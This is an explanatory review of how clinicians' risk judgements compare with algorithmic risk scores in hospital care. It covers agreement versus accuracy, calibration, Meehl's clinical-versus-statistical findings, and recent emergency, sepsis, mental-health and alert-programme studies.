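# Clinicians' judgement and algorithmic risk estimates: how far they disagree, why, and how models can be brought into line with clinical knowledge

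## What is being compared, and how agreement differs from accuracy

Doctors and nurses routinely judge how likely a patient is to die, suddenly get worse, or be back in hospital a week after going home. These judgements guide much of hospital care, including who gets an intensive care bed. Many hospitals now also use software that estimates the same risks from the patient's record, and its estimates often differ from the clinician's. Someone then has to decide whether to act on one estimate or combine the two. In the longer term, engineers can also alter the model to fit what clinicians believe. Whether they should depends on what the disagreement means, which is hard to establish.

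A risk estimate is a probability that a patient will have a stated outcome within a stated time, such as a 12% chance of death within 30 days. A risk score is an estimate that a fixed rule or a trained model computes from recorded data. Some scores need only a pencil. CURB-65, a rule for pneumonia, gives one point each for confusion, raised blood urea, fast breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or more, and each total corresponds to a death rate among earlier patients. Others come from a regression formula of the form

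log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where p is the risk, the x's are facts about the patient and the b's are weights that a computer fitted to past cases. Machine-learning models replace the sum with something more elaborate, but they share one property with the pencil rule: the same inputs give the same answer every time.

Clinical judgement, or gestalt, is the overall estimate a clinician forms from the record and bedside observation without following a fixed rule. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) distinguishes it from algorithmic prediction by how each method combines the facts, not by whether those facts are numbers or impressions. A doctor can weigh laboratory values informally, and a formula can include a nurse's description of a patient as "withdrawn".

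### Getting an estimate out of a clinician

The most direct way to get a clinician's judgement of risk is to ask for a number from 0 to 100. The answer is a probability, so a researcher can use every method described below to check it against what happened.

A less demanding method is the surprise question, "Would you be surprised if this patient died within a given time?" Zelis, Mauritz and colleagues (2019), in *Short-term mortality in older medical emergency patients can be predicted*, asked nurses and physicians in two Dutch emergency departments a 30-day version, answered on a scale from 1 to 5. They also asked how severely ill the patient was and how concerned the respondent felt. The study covered 602 patients aged 65 or over, of whom 66 (11%) died within 30 days. The nurse and physician answered independently, straight after the patient arrived, before taking a history or seeing any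 test results. The study therefore measured first impressions, mostly from junior staff (the physicians had a median of two years' experience), and the same people might have answered differently an hour later, after seeing the blood results.

Clinicians' ratings on a five-point scale put patients in order of risk but don't give a percentage risk for each patient. Neither does a clinician's ranking of the patients on a ward from most to least likely to deteriorate.

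Finally, a researcher can infer a doctor's prediction from a decision instead of asking for it. If a doctor orders a test for a heart attack, the doctor presumably thought a heart attack likely enough to look for. Grove and Meehl argue that nobody can choose an intervention without some belief about how it will change the chances of good and bad outcomes, and that doing nothing is also a choice. The method needs little new data collection, since hospitals record millions of decisions. Its weakness is that a decision reflects more than risk. Two doctors who both put the chance at 5% may act differently because one has no free bed or fears a lawsuit.

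### One hundred patients

In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, 10 die. A clinician and a model each flag 20 patients as high-risk, including 7 of the 10 who die. They flag 10 patients in common, and 5 of those die.

| Who flags the patient | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| Clinician only | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| Model only | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| Neither | 70 | 1 | 1.4% |

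Sensitivity is the share of deaths that a rater flags, here 7 of 10. Specificity is the share of survivors that a rater does not flag, here 77 of 90, or 86%. The clinician and the model have the same sensitivity and specificity.

Now for agreement. They coincide on 80 patients, the 10 whom both flag and the 70 whom neither does. That sounds like a lot, but two raters who each flagged a fifth of the patients at random would coincide on 68 on average: 4 flagged by both and 64 by neither. Kappa corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that there could have been:

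κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

So two equally accurate raters disagree on 20 patients in 100, and kappa is well below 1. Equal accuracy barely constrains kappa in this example. Each rater makes 16 mistakes, 3 missed deaths and 13 false alarms. If both make them on the same 16 patients, they never disagree and kappa is 1. If they make them on entirely different patients, they disagree on 32 patients and kappa is 0. Either way, each catches 7 deaths with 20 flags. A high kappa does not imply competence either, since two raters who flagged the same 20 survivors would agree perfectly and miss every death.

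If a ward flags every patient whom either the clinician or the model rates as high-risk, it catches 9 deaths with 30 flags. If it requires both ratings to be high, it catches 5 deaths with 10 flags. The choice depends on the threshold, the estimated risk above which someone acts. A threshold of 20% means accepting four needless interventions for each one that a dying patient gets, and 20% is also the death rate among the disputed patients, those rated high-risk by only one of the two. If the intervention is only an extra round of observations, the threshold might sensibly be 5%, and the ward should flag on either rating. If it is a dangerous drug and the threshold is 40%, the ward should require both.

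The "either" rule looks better than the model alone partly because it flags 30 patients instead of 20. The model alone might have flagged 8 or 9 of the patients who died if it had been set to flag 30. Anyone who claims that a second opinion helps should compare the options at the same number of flags.

Sensitivity and specificity describe a single cut-off. Researchers usually report discrimination as the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who dies ranks above a randomly chosen survivor, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The example has 10 × 90 = 900 pairs of one patient who died and one survivor. The clinician and the model each flagged only the patient who died in 539 pairs, and flagged both patients or neither in 322. Each therefore has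 an AUROC of (539 + 161) / 900, or 0.78.

Discrimination depends only on how a model ranks patients by risk. Calibration is how closely its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Suppose the model gives each flagged patient a 35% risk and everyone else 4%. Those figures are about right, since 7 of the 20 flagged patients die and 3 of the other 80. A second model that gives 70% and 8% has the same AUROC but doubles every risk estimate. With a treatment threshold of 50%, a ward using the second model would treat the 20 flagged patients, while a ward using the first would treat no one. A clinician and a model can therefore rank patients identically by risk and still disagree about whom to treat.

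Two well-calibrated estimates can differ for the same patient. Grove and Meehl illustrate this with Meehl's own chance of dying within the year. An insurer would start with the death rate for white men of 75. A damaged heart valve raises the figure, a five-mile daily walk lowers it, and an enlarged left ventricle raises it again. Each resulting figure is the correct frequency for the group it describes. If a model puts a patient's risk at 10% and the doctor puts it at 30%, one of them may be badly calibrated or they may be using different facts, and that patient's outcome alone cannot show which.

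The Dutch emergency study shows the same pattern in real patients, but compares nurses with physicians rather than clinicians with a model. On the surprise question, Zelis and colleagues found similar AUROCs for nurses (0.73) and physicians (0.74). Yet the intraclass correlation between their answers, a measure of agreement related to kappa and used for graded scales, was only 0.33, which the study classes as poor. On the severity rating, 40% of the 58 patients whom both nurse and physician rated as severely ill died, compared with 6% of the 399 whom neither rated that way. When only the nurse rated the patient as severely ill, 13% died. Agreement was therefore informative, but nurse and physician could agree and still be wrong. About 24 of the patients whom neither rated as severely ill died, about as many as the 23 or so deaths among those whom both did.

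The same study shows how cut-offs can distort a comparison. Nurses' and physicians' ratings of concern had the same AUROC, 0.75, but the best cut-off was 3 on the scale for nurses and 4 for physicians. At those cut-offs, nurses had a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 55%, while physicians had a sensitivity of 55% and a specificity of 83%. These differences come mostly from the cut-offs, which the researchers chose after seeing the results. The sensitivities alone would give the misleading impression that nurses are far better at spotting patients who will die.

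### Meehl's question

Psychologists and sociologists were comparing formulas with experts long before hospitals had computers. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 facts (such as type of crime, age and earlier offences) were favourable for each of 3,000 men paroled from Illinois prisons. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. According to Grove and Meehl, the psychiatrists did slightly better than the count at predicting success on parole and much worse at predicting failure, and they left a sizable share of the cases undecided.

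In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Paul Meehl, a clinical psychologist at the University of Minnesota, gathered about 20 studies that tested whether a clinician who thinks over a set of facts about a person predicts better than a formula that adds them up. The formula equalled or beat the clinicians in essentially every study. Meehl scored one study for the clinicians, but it had a statistical error and should have counted as a tie. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of Meehl's work, lists among his main contributions making the choice between clinician and formula a central question in applied psychology and defending it against people who thought it a false one.

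In an early hospital study, published in 1941, Wittman built a 30-item scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Among the 56 patients who went into remission, the scale was right for 90% and the psychiatrists for 52%. The items were largely psychiatrists' impressions, some very speculative, such as whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. The weights came from earlier literature and guesswork. So the psychiatrists' observations evidently carried information, but the psychiatrists combined them poorly.

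In 1989 Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl restated the case for formulas in the journal *Science*. In 2000 Grove, Zald and colleagues statistically pooled the results of earlier studies in a meta-analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, and found that formulas were on average about 10% more accurate than clinicians. Formulas substantially outperformed clinicians in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

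Grove and Meehl describe a search that found 136 studies with 617 separate comparisons between clinicians and formulas. The subjects included medical diagnosis and prognosis, parole violations, success in job training and company bankruptcies. The analysts counted a study as favouring one side only if the gap was big enough to matter, roughly a hit rate of 60% against 50%. By that standard, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 were about even and 8 favoured the clinician. Those 8 studies had no profession or subject in common, and the clinicians' experience made little or no difference.

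This is strong evidence that experts are not reliably better than simple arithmetic on a wide range of tasks. It is somewhat weaker evidence about hospitals today, for three reasons. The headline figures pool medicine with other fields. Nearly half the studies were ties, and Grove and Meehl think it fair to score a tie for the formula because formulas are cheaper, but that argument is weaker where a doctor has to examine the patient anyway. The most important reason is a rule for including studies. Clinicians could have more information than the formula, and in most of the studies they did, but the analysts left out any study in which each side had facts that the other lacked. This rule allowed a clean test of Meehl's question, but it excluded the normal situation on a modern ward, where a model uses years of laboratory results that nobody has time to read, while the nurse can see that the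 patient has turned grey. Hospital studies that compare clinicians with current models bear on that situation more directly.

### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the best-known argument for overriding a formula. Suppose a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night, but the researcher then learns that the professor has broken a thigh bone and is in a hip cast. The researcher should ignore the formula, because the injury rules out the trip and is too rare for anyone to have built it in. There may also be many such facts, each rare, which together affect a fair number of patients.

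Dawes, Faust and Meehl argued in 1989 that clinicians who are free to override a formula see too many "broken legs", or cases that seem to justify an exception, so their wrong corrections outnumber the right ones. Grove and Meehl reach the same conclusion by arithmetic. Where clinician and formula agree, they are right equally often, so any difference in overall accuracy must come from the cases where they disagree. If clinicians were usually right when they departed from the formula, they would beat it overall. They do not, so their departures are wrong more often than right.

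They add that the cinema example is unusually clear-cut, because anyone can verify a hip cast and everyone knows what it does to a person's mobility. A parole board's feeling that a particular prisoner is different has neither advantage. Medicine seems to fall somewhere in between. A patient's refusal of dialysis is about as reliable as evidence as a hip cast, but a vague sense that someone "looks better today" is not.

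The arithmetic is correct but shows slightly less than it first appears to. In the studies that ended in a tie, it implies only that departures were right about as often as they were wrong. It also treats all mistakes as equal. In the 100-patient example, the clinician flags 10 people whom the model does not, and 8 of them survive, so most of those flags are wrong. A ward willing to do ten extra checks to identify two more patients who would die should still want the clinician's flags.

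Grove and Meehl raise a complication for their own argument: many disagreements with a formula are not deliberate exceptions, but occur because a tired or inconsistent clinician has weighed the same facts a little differently from last time. Suppose that 5 of 20 disagreements are real broken legs, and the clinician is right in 4 of them. The other 15 come from inconsistency, and the clinician is right in 5. The clinician is then right in 9 of the 20 cases and the formula in 11. But telling the clinician to stop making exceptions for broken legs would lower the clinician's score to 6, because the inconsistency would remain. The best policy is to follow the formula except for the broken legs, which scores 14. Grove and Meehl suggest that clinicians keep the right to override the formula but set a high bar for using it. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested the idea.

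### Questions to keep apart

Much of the argument about doctors and algorithms runs together questions that need different evidence.

One question is whether clinicians or algorithms predict outcomes better. To answer it, a researcher needs both estimates for the same patients at the same moment, and then the patients' outcomes. Statistics that measure agreement between the two estimates don't show which is more accurate.

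Another question is whether the clinician has information that the model lacks, or the reverse. Comparing their overall accuracy cannot answer this, whether they tie or one is clearly better. A researcher can test it by holding one estimate fixed and checking whether the other still separates higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones. In the example, the clinician flags 10 of the 80 patients whom the model does not flag, and 20% of those 10 die, compared with 1.4% of the other 70. The clinician's judgement therefore adds information to the model's flag, even though the clinician is no more accurate overall. The figures are symmetrical, so the model's flag also adds information to the clinician's judgement. With real data, a researcher would have to use the model's full score, because a flag does not distinguish a patient just below the cut-off from one far below it.

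Whether to change the model is a separate question, which the answers to the other two do not settle. A model may predict better than clinicians on average and still need repair because it contains a pattern they have good reason to distrust. A clinician may also be clearly right about a patient when the model needs no repair. For example, the formula for predicting cinema visits does not need refitting because one professor is in a cast. It is more sensible to let someone who has seen the cast overrule the prediction.

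## Studies that ask clinicians for an estimate and wait for the outcome

Several research teams have asked clinicians for an estimate before the patient left, run a model on the same patient, and waited for the outcome. The estimates are recorded before anyone knows the outcome, so hindsight can't influence them. Most recent studies of this kind come from emergency departments, which see many patients and can find out within weeks or months how they fared. Researchers built each model for a single prediction task, and none is a general-purpose language model, so the results don't show the limits of what newer AI could do.

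The model usually predicts better than the clinicians, though often by less than the headline figures suggest. In one large study of sepsis, the doctors predicted clearly better than the model.

### The Maastricht trial

MARS-ED, a randomised trial at the university hospital in Maastricht in the Netherlands, compared physicians with a model called RISKINDEX. The model estimates a patient's risk of death within 31 days from age, sex and at least four routine blood tests from the first two hours in the emergency department. *Machine learning for risk stratification in the emergency department (MARS-ED) study protocol* (van Dam, van Doorn and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. Physicians assessed the patient fully and then answered the surprise question for a 31-day period with yes or no. They also rated from 1 to 10 how concerned they were about the patient and how severe they found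 the illness. By then they had examined and talked to the patient, and had presumably seen the blood results the model used.

ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026), a medical-news summary of the results, reports that 90 of the 1,303 patients (6.9%) died within 31 days. The model's AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.76 for the physicians' severity rating, 0.74 for their concern rating and 0.73 for the surprise question. The model's 95% confidence interval ran from 0.78 to 0.90, so it was probably better than the physicians, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The model also had a larger area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the share of flagged patients who die as the cut-off moves. It scored 0.33, compared with 0.20 to 0.22 for the physicians' answers. Guessing would score about 0.07, the death rate.

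People with more information did worse, which is a little odd. One reason may be that two of the three questions are not about death. A 25-year-old with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, is severely ill but will almost certainly survive. A frail 90-year-old with a mild chest infection looks less ill but may die. A physician who rates the first patient 9 for severity and the second 4 has answered the question correctly, but this lowers the AUROC if only the older patient dies. The third question, the surprise question, is about death but allows only two answers.

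The physicians may also have made poor use of the blood results. On the surprise question they did no better than the physicians in the study by Zelis and colleagues (0.74), who answered before any tests. This is only weak evidence that physicians gained little from the results that gave the model nearly all its accuracy, because the patients and answer scales differed between the studies. Less experienced physicians did worse in MARS-ED, whereas experience made little difference in the older studies that Grove and Meehl reviewed.

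The physicians did perform at least as well as older scores. NEWS, APACHE II and SOFA, which hospitals use to grade how ill a patient is, had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.75. The model did worse than in earlier tests at three other hospitals, where its AUROCs were 0.88 to 0.98.

The trial also measured whether the score changed anything. A computer assigned 644 patients to a group whose physicians saw the score after they had answered the questions and made a preliminary plan. The researchers showed the score next to the average death risk for emergency patients of the same age and sex. The score matched the physician's expectation in 46.8% of cases, was higher in 26.6% and lower in 24.6%. This measures disagreement directly but loosely, because the physicians never stated a percentage of their own. To learn who was right, one would need the death rate among the roughly 170 patients whose score was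 higher than the physician expected.

Physicians changed the treatment plan for one patient in 644, which makes a true rate much above 1% unlikely. Admissions, length of stay and use of intensive care were similar in the two groups, and 45 patients died in each. In a subgroup, physicians gave the score a median of 2 for added value, which ReachMD describes as low. But these results apply to a score that arrived late and came with no advice. A 31-day death risk does not identify what is wrong with the patient, and many of the patients at highest risk were probably going to be admitted anyway (62.5% of all patients were). Other experiments have tested the separate question of whether clinicians make better estimates when they see a score.

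### What a yes-or-no answer costs

Haimovich, Erion-Barner and colleagues (2026), in *Improving End-of-Life Screening in the Emergency Department With Collaborative Artificial Intelligence*, asked physicians at an American teaching hospital whether they would be surprised if a patient aged 65 or over died within six months. The physicians answered at the end of the emergency visit, when they decided where the patient should go next. The researchers compared the answers with predictions from the Geriatric End-of-Life Screening Tool (GEST), a model that uses laboratory results, vital signs, demographic facts and medical history to find people who might benefit from a conversation about end-of-life care. Haimovich, Burke and colleagues (2024) had already reported, in *Geriatric End-of-Life Screening Tool Prediction of 6-Month Mortality in Older Patients*, that GEST performed well in 82,371 emergency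 visits.

Physicians answered for 3,479 patients, of whom 13.3% died within six months. They would not have been surprised by 83.8% of those deaths (their sensitivity), but they gave the same answer for almost half of the survivors, a specificity of 50.8%. GEST produces a continuous score, so the researchers could set its cut-off to match the physicians on one measure and compare the other. At the same sensitivity, GEST had a specificity of 61.5%, which in this group means about 320 fewer false alarms. At the same specificity, it had a sensitivity of 90.0%, or about 29 more deaths identified.

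The researchers call this a modest advantage, which seems right. The AUROCs make it look larger. A yes-or-no answer has only one cut-off. If it has sensitivity *s* and specificity *p*, and ties count as half, then

AUROC = *sp* + ½[*s*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *s*)*p*] = (*s* + *p*) / 2

The surprise question has an AUROC of 0.67, against 0.79 for GEST. If GEST's output were also reduced to yes or no, its AUROC would be 0.70 or 0.73, depending on which of the matched cut-offs was used. Between half and three-quarters of the apparent gap therefore arises because the surprise question allows only a yes-or-no answer.

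*Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (Nover, Bai and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, shows the same thing. Triage nurses at six Mount Sinai hospitals in New York recorded whether they expected each adult patient to be admitted. In two months, 574 nurses made predictions for 46,912 visits, after exclusions. The researchers trained a model on about 1.8 million earlier visits and ran it on the same visits the nurses had assessed. One part of the model used structured data such as age, vital signs and past diagnoses, and the other was a small language model that processed the triage note. Neither the nurses nor the model had laboratory results or scans.

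At a cut-off of 30%, the nurses were right 81.6% of the time and the model 85.4%. Accuracy is a poor measure here because only 19.4% of the patients were admitted. Predicting that every patient would go home would be right 80.6% of the time but identify no admissions. Sensitivity and specificity are more informative. The nurses identified 64.8% of admissions, with a specificity of 85.7%. Judging from the published figures for neighbouring cut-offs, the model would identify about 75% at that specificity.

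| AUROC | Clinicians, yes or no | Model, full score | Model, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haimovich and colleagues, death in six months | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.70 to 0.73 |
| Nover and colleagues, admission | 0.75 | 0.89 | about 0.80 |

Only the full-score figures are published. The others are calculated from the formula and the sensitivities and specificities above. The model is still ahead in both rows, so the form of the answer explains only part of its lead.

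A full score is more useful in practice than a yes or no because a hospital can move the cut-off to suit the staff it has. It can't do that with the surprise question, where each clinician privately decides how unlikely a death must be before it counts as surprising. Researchers could get around this by asking clinicians for a number. In *Association of Emergency Clinicians' Assessment of Mortality Risk With Actual 1-Month Mortality*, emergency clinicians reported for one in five older patients that they would not be surprised if the patient died within a month. The odds of death were 2.4 times as high for those patients as for the others, but the researchers still judged the question a poor screening tool on its own.

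### Fifteen minutes after arrival

*Early Physician Gestalt Versus Usual Screening Tools for the Prediction of Sepsis* (Knack, Scott and colleagues, 2024) found that physicians predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, better than the usual screening tools did. The study took place in the emergency department of an American city hospital, among critically ill patients whose diagnosis was not obvious. At 15 and 60 minutes after each patient arrived, physicians rated the likelihood of sepsis from 0 to 100. The study covered 2,484 encounters with 59 senior physicians, and 275 of the patients (11%) left hospital with a diagnosis of sepsis.

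At 15 minutes the physicians' AUROC was 0.90. The AUROC was 0.84 for a regression model with variables selected automatically from the data available by then, and 0.66 or 0.67 for four standard scores. The results at 60 minutes were similar.

The obvious explanation is that the scores lacked data. Morgenstern (2024), in *Gestalt is better than decision tools for identifying sepsis*, a critique by an emergency physician, reports that at 15 minutes 59% of patients had enough data for the Modified Early Warning Score, 7% for SIRS (a set of signs of inflammation) and 2% for the full SOFA score. The proportions were still low after an hour. A physician can form an impression from whatever is available, while SOFA needs blood results that may not exist yet. *Clinical Gestalt to Predict Bacterial Infection and Mortality in Emergency Department Patients* makes the same point about several sepsis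 scores.

Missing data cannot fully explain the scores' poor results. The quick version of SOFA uses three bedside signs (breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state), and every patient had enough data for it, but it still reached only 0.67. A more likely reason is that these scores measure how ill someone is, and everyone in the study was critically ill. Morgenstern notes that a diagnosis of sepsis requires a clinical judgement that there is an infection as well as a positive score. A physician can learn that a patient has had a cough and shivering for three days, or see an infected wound, but the scores include neither. The regression model is therefore the more demanding comparison for the physicians, and it scored 0.06 lower than they did.

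Clinicians' bedside impressions also did well in *Updating the International Early Warning Score with frailty and comparing to gestalt*, a study of 774 emergency patients. Ambulance crews predicted critical illness within three days with an AUROC of 0.78, doctors with 0.83 and nurses with 0.84. A score based mainly on vital signs reached 0.64, with or without a rating of the patient's frailty, and an index of breathing and oxygen levels reached 0.69.

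Clinicians tend to predict outcomes more accurately than simple scores over the next few days, and less accurately than models with a full set of blood results over the next month or more. Clinicians may be better at short-range prediction, since a bluish face or laboured breathing is a better guide to the next few hours than to the next several months. The difference could also come from the models, because the short-range studies compared clinicians with weaker ones and no study here varied the time span while keeping the model the same.

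### Doctors who judge from the record alone

van Doorn, Stassen and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of machine learning models versus clinical evaluation for mortality prediction*, took away the clinician's main advantage. They used old records of patients who had come to the Maastricht emergency department with sepsis. They trained a model on 1,244 of them and kept back 100, of whom 13 had died within 31 days. Four physicians then predicted who had died, using the laboratory and clinical data in simulated health records. They never saw the patients.

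The model correctly predicted 92% of the deaths and the physicians 72% on average, with specificities of 78% and 74%. The model's AUROC was 0.85 and the physicians' was 0.74. Each AUROC is almost exactly the mean of the corresponding sensitivity and specificity, which suggests that the researchers scored both the model and the physicians at a single cut-off. The form of their answers therefore doesn't explain the gap in AUROC.

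Only 13 patients died, so the difference between a sensitivity of 92% (12 deaths) and 72% (between 9 and 10) is only two or three patients. The paper's confidence interval for the model's sensitivity, 87% to 95%, is far too narrow. The usual exact method gives about 64% to nearly 100% for 12 out of 13. The published interval seems to have been calculated as if all 100 patients had died.

The researchers acknowledge that they may have underestimated the physicians, who could not see the patient. Such a design still has some value.

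It is a reasonable test of who reads a record better, which is close to Meehl's original question, and it lets several doctors judge the same patients. The four doctors agreed only moderately, with kappas between 0.46 and 0.67, and the two consultants predicted more of the deaths than the two residents did. But this kind of test is weak evidence of how a doctor at the bedside would compare.

Even the model's information depended partly on doctors' judgement. Its inputs included whether each blood test had been done, and doctors order some tests only when they are worried.

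### Outcomes that clinicians help to produce

In their sepsis study, Knack and colleagues took the diagnosis in the patient's discharge records as the correct answer. A physician who suspects sepsis at 15 minutes will probably order blood cultures, give antibiotics and write the suspicion in the notes. Doctors on the ward read those notes, and the final diagnosis is based partly on them. Some of the physicians' accuracy may therefore come from their own influence on that diagnosis, an advantage the scores did not have.

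Morgenstern, who admits to disliking decision tools, argues instead that the diagnosis was unfair to the physicians. Ten patients they had rated as unlikely to have sepsis were later diagnosed with it, but the brief descriptions suggest that most of them may have developed it after leaving the emergency department. All ten received antibiotics there anyway. Both effects are plausible, and they bias the results in opposite directions. Independent experts could reduce the first problem by reviewing each case without seeing the first physician's opinion, and could address the second by dating the start of the infection.

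Hospital admission raises a similar difficulty. The Mount Sinai nurses were predicting a colleague's decision, and that colleague could read their triage notes. If a doctor admits someone who could safely have gone home, a nurse or model that predicted the admission is still counted as correct.

Death is a much firmer outcome, but treatment affects it too. If a physician spots a dangerous bleed and stops it, a correct warning will look like a false alarm. If a physician decides that a patient is dying and advises against intensive care, the prediction becomes more likely to come true. MARS-ED and the GEST study have this limitation, as does every study that follows patients under treatment.

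### Self-harm and suicide

*Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial* (Pontén, Flygare and colleagues, 2024) is a mental health study that used almost no laboratory data. It included 138 Swedish adolescents who repeatedly injured themselves without intending to die. After a face-to-face assessment and before internet-based therapy began, a clinician predicted whether each patient would have stopped self-injuring by one month after treatment. The researchers also used a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to make predictions from 44 facts that the clinicians also had.

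The clinicians were right in 63% of cases and the model in 67%, a difference of about five patients. The AUROCs were 0.65 for the clinicians and 0.70 for the model, with widely overlapping intervals. Neither did well, and a study this small could have missed a real difference between them.

The clinicians and the model made different mistakes. The clinicians correctly identified 74% of the patients who stopped but only 52% of those who did not, compared with 61% and 72% for the model. The clinicians were too hopeful. They expected 80 of 131 patients (61%) to stop, and 60 of the 117 with a known outcome (51%) did. The researchers had also planned to test predictions of overall improvement, but dropped the idea partly because clinicians predicted improvement for 98% of patients.

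Suicidal behaviour is even harder to predict. *Development and validation of the Durham Risk Score* (Kimbrel, Beckham and colleagues, 2021) summarises earlier work on clinicians' predictions. A meta-analysis by Woodford and colleagues put clinicians' sensitivity for later self-harm at 31% and their specificity at 85%. Kimbrel and colleagues calculate an AUROC of 0.60 from the raw counts in that meta-analysis, which cover 22,499 cases. In a 2018 study by Randall and colleagues, clinicians did somewhat better than a standard questionnaire at predicting suicide attempts (0.73 against 0.67) but worse at predicting deaths by suicide (0.55 against 0.68). The result for deaths is weak evidence, because the interval around the 0.55 runs from 0.36 to 0.73.

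The Durham Risk Score, a checklist, reached 0.92 for suicide attempts. This isn't comparable with the clinicians' 0.60, because most people in the Durham study came from a survey of the general population, and nearly half had no history of psychiatric disorder. Such people are easy to rank below someone who has already attempted suicide. Clinicians mostly have to tell apart patients who are all in some distress.

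### Whether the clinician's answer improves the model

Haimovich and colleagues fitted a regression that combined GEST with the physicians' answers to the surprise question, to test whether the physicians knew something that GEST's inputs leave out. The AUROC rose only from 0.79 to 0.80, which is within the margin of error.

Calibration improved more. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted and actual death rates across groups of patients with similar predicted risk, fell from 0.042 to 0.01, or from about four percentage points to one. That drop matters when 13.3% of patients die. The physicians' estimates may not explain all of it, because fitting a new regression to a hospital's own patients tends to correct estimates that run too high or too low there, whatever variable is added. A comparison with GEST alone, refitted to the same patients, would separate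 the effect of refitting from that of the physicians' estimates.

The researchers also modelled a pathway in which GEST scores every patient and physicians answer the surprise question only for those at intermediate risk, where the answer could change whether the hospital offers an intervention. As few as 5% of patients would need the question. Asking about fewer patients is appealing because physicians had answered the question for only 37.6% of the 9,256 eligible patients. The low response rate is also a reason for caution, since physicians may have skipped the question on the busiest shifts or for the hardest cases.

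Adding the clinicians' predictions did not improve the model in the Swedish study either. At Mount Sinai, Nover and colleagues combined the nurse's answer with the model's in a vote, and accuracy fell from 86.7% to 86.2%. They concluded that the nurses contributed nothing extra, but the test was weak. Because the rule required more than half of the two votes, it predicted admission only when the nurse and the model both did. A nurse could therefore remove a predicted admission but never add one. At the 50% cut-off used for the vote, the model missed more than half of all admissions, and those were the cases where a nurse might have helped.

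A better reason to expect little gain is that the model already contained much of what the nurses had noticed. Its inputs included the triage nurse's note and urgency level, and the urgency level was among its strongest single predictors.

Nover and colleagues cite an earlier study by Cameron and colleagues in which nurses did worse than a simple scoring tool overall, but better than it when they felt sure that a patient would be admitted. The Mount Sinai nurses could answer only yes or no, without saying how confident they were, so the researchers could not check whether the same was true of them.

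## Disagreements recorded while a model is in use

Once a hospital is using a risk model, it can ask for a clinician's opinion each time the model raises an alert. The answers come from routine care and cost little to collect. They also suggest much less disagreement than studies in which clinicians estimate risk independently, partly because clinicians are asked a different question and partly because they are asked only about patients who triggered an alert.

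BJC HealthCare, a hospital group in St Louis, runs a model that estimates, on the day after admission, the risk that a patient will die within 30 days. An alert prompts the doctor to hold a goals-of-care discussion about which treatments the patient would want if they became gravely ill. *We want them to trust us, but can we trust them?* (Saleska, Van Vleck and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,830 alerts that hospitalists (doctors who look after patients on general wards) answered between December 2020 and December 2024. The hospitalists disagreed with 15.7% of them. They disagreed more often when the patient was younger or less severely ill, and for certain diagnoses, including COVID-19. Earlier research cited in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* similarly found that clinicians accept alerts more readily for patients who are over 65 or have many illnesses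 and medicines.

These may be sensible corrections, but doctors could also be counting the same fact twice. According to Healthcare Innovation's *How BJC HealthCare Got Better at Advanced Care Planning Discussions*, the model uses almost every structured item in the record, so it has presumably already lowered a 50-year-old's risk to account for age. If the score is still high, other factors are raising it, and a doctor who lowers the estimate because the patient is young is adjusting for age a second time.

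### What clinicians are agreeing to

A doctor who thinks the model exaggerates a patient's risk can still accept its alert if they think the discussion it prompts would help the patient. In a conference talk reported by Healthcare Innovation, a medical director at BJC said that the alert asks whether the doctor would like to hold the discussion, "or should we do it for you?" *Improving End-of-Life Care through AI-Based Clinical Decision Support* (Saleska, Moore and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for patients with no earlier discussion on record, 54% of the physicians who responded chose to hold the discussion themselves and 24% asked the palliative care team to do it.

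The scores were indeed too high in an early trial of the programme, described in *Advanced Care Planning for Hospitalized Patients Following Clinician Notification of Patient Mortality* (Chi, Kim and colleagues, 2023). The 168 patients whose physicians received a message had a mean score of 0.44, but only 11 (7%) died within 30 days of admission. The messages can't explain the gap, because 168 matched patients at hospitals that sent no messages also had a mean score of 0.44, and 18 of them (11%) died. The score covers discharge to hospice care as well as death, and the researchers had excluded many of the sickest patients, so it may have been more accurate for the hospital as a whole. Still, a physician who read 0.44 as a 44% chance of death would have been right to object that it was too high.

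Four community mental health teams in Birmingham, England, assessed predictions from a model that estimates a patient's risk of a mental health crisis within 28 days. Every two weeks for about six months, each team received a list of the 25 patients with the highest scores. *Machine learning model to predict mental health crises from electronic health records* (Garriga, Mas and colleagues, 2022) reports that the teams disagreed with only 7% of the 935 predictions they assessed, ranging from 3% in one team to 12% in another. Yet on the same form they rated 38% of the patients as low risk, which seems to contradict their low rate of disagreement.

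The wording of the form explains much of this. It asked whether the team would take any action, and "do not agree" was one of five possible answers. The most common answer (65%) was that the team was already managing the risk. Even if all 65 disagreements concerned patients whom the teams rated as low risk, the teams gave another 286 patients that rating without recording a disagreement.

A "low" rating may not contradict the model. In the Birmingham data, a crisis began within 28 days in about 4% of cases. At a cut-off with a sensitivity of 58% and a specificity of 85%, roughly one in seven flagged patients would have a crisis in that time. The patients on a team's list probably had higher risks than that, but the rating scale had no percentages, so a nurse could agree that a patient belonged near the top of the list and still call the risk low.

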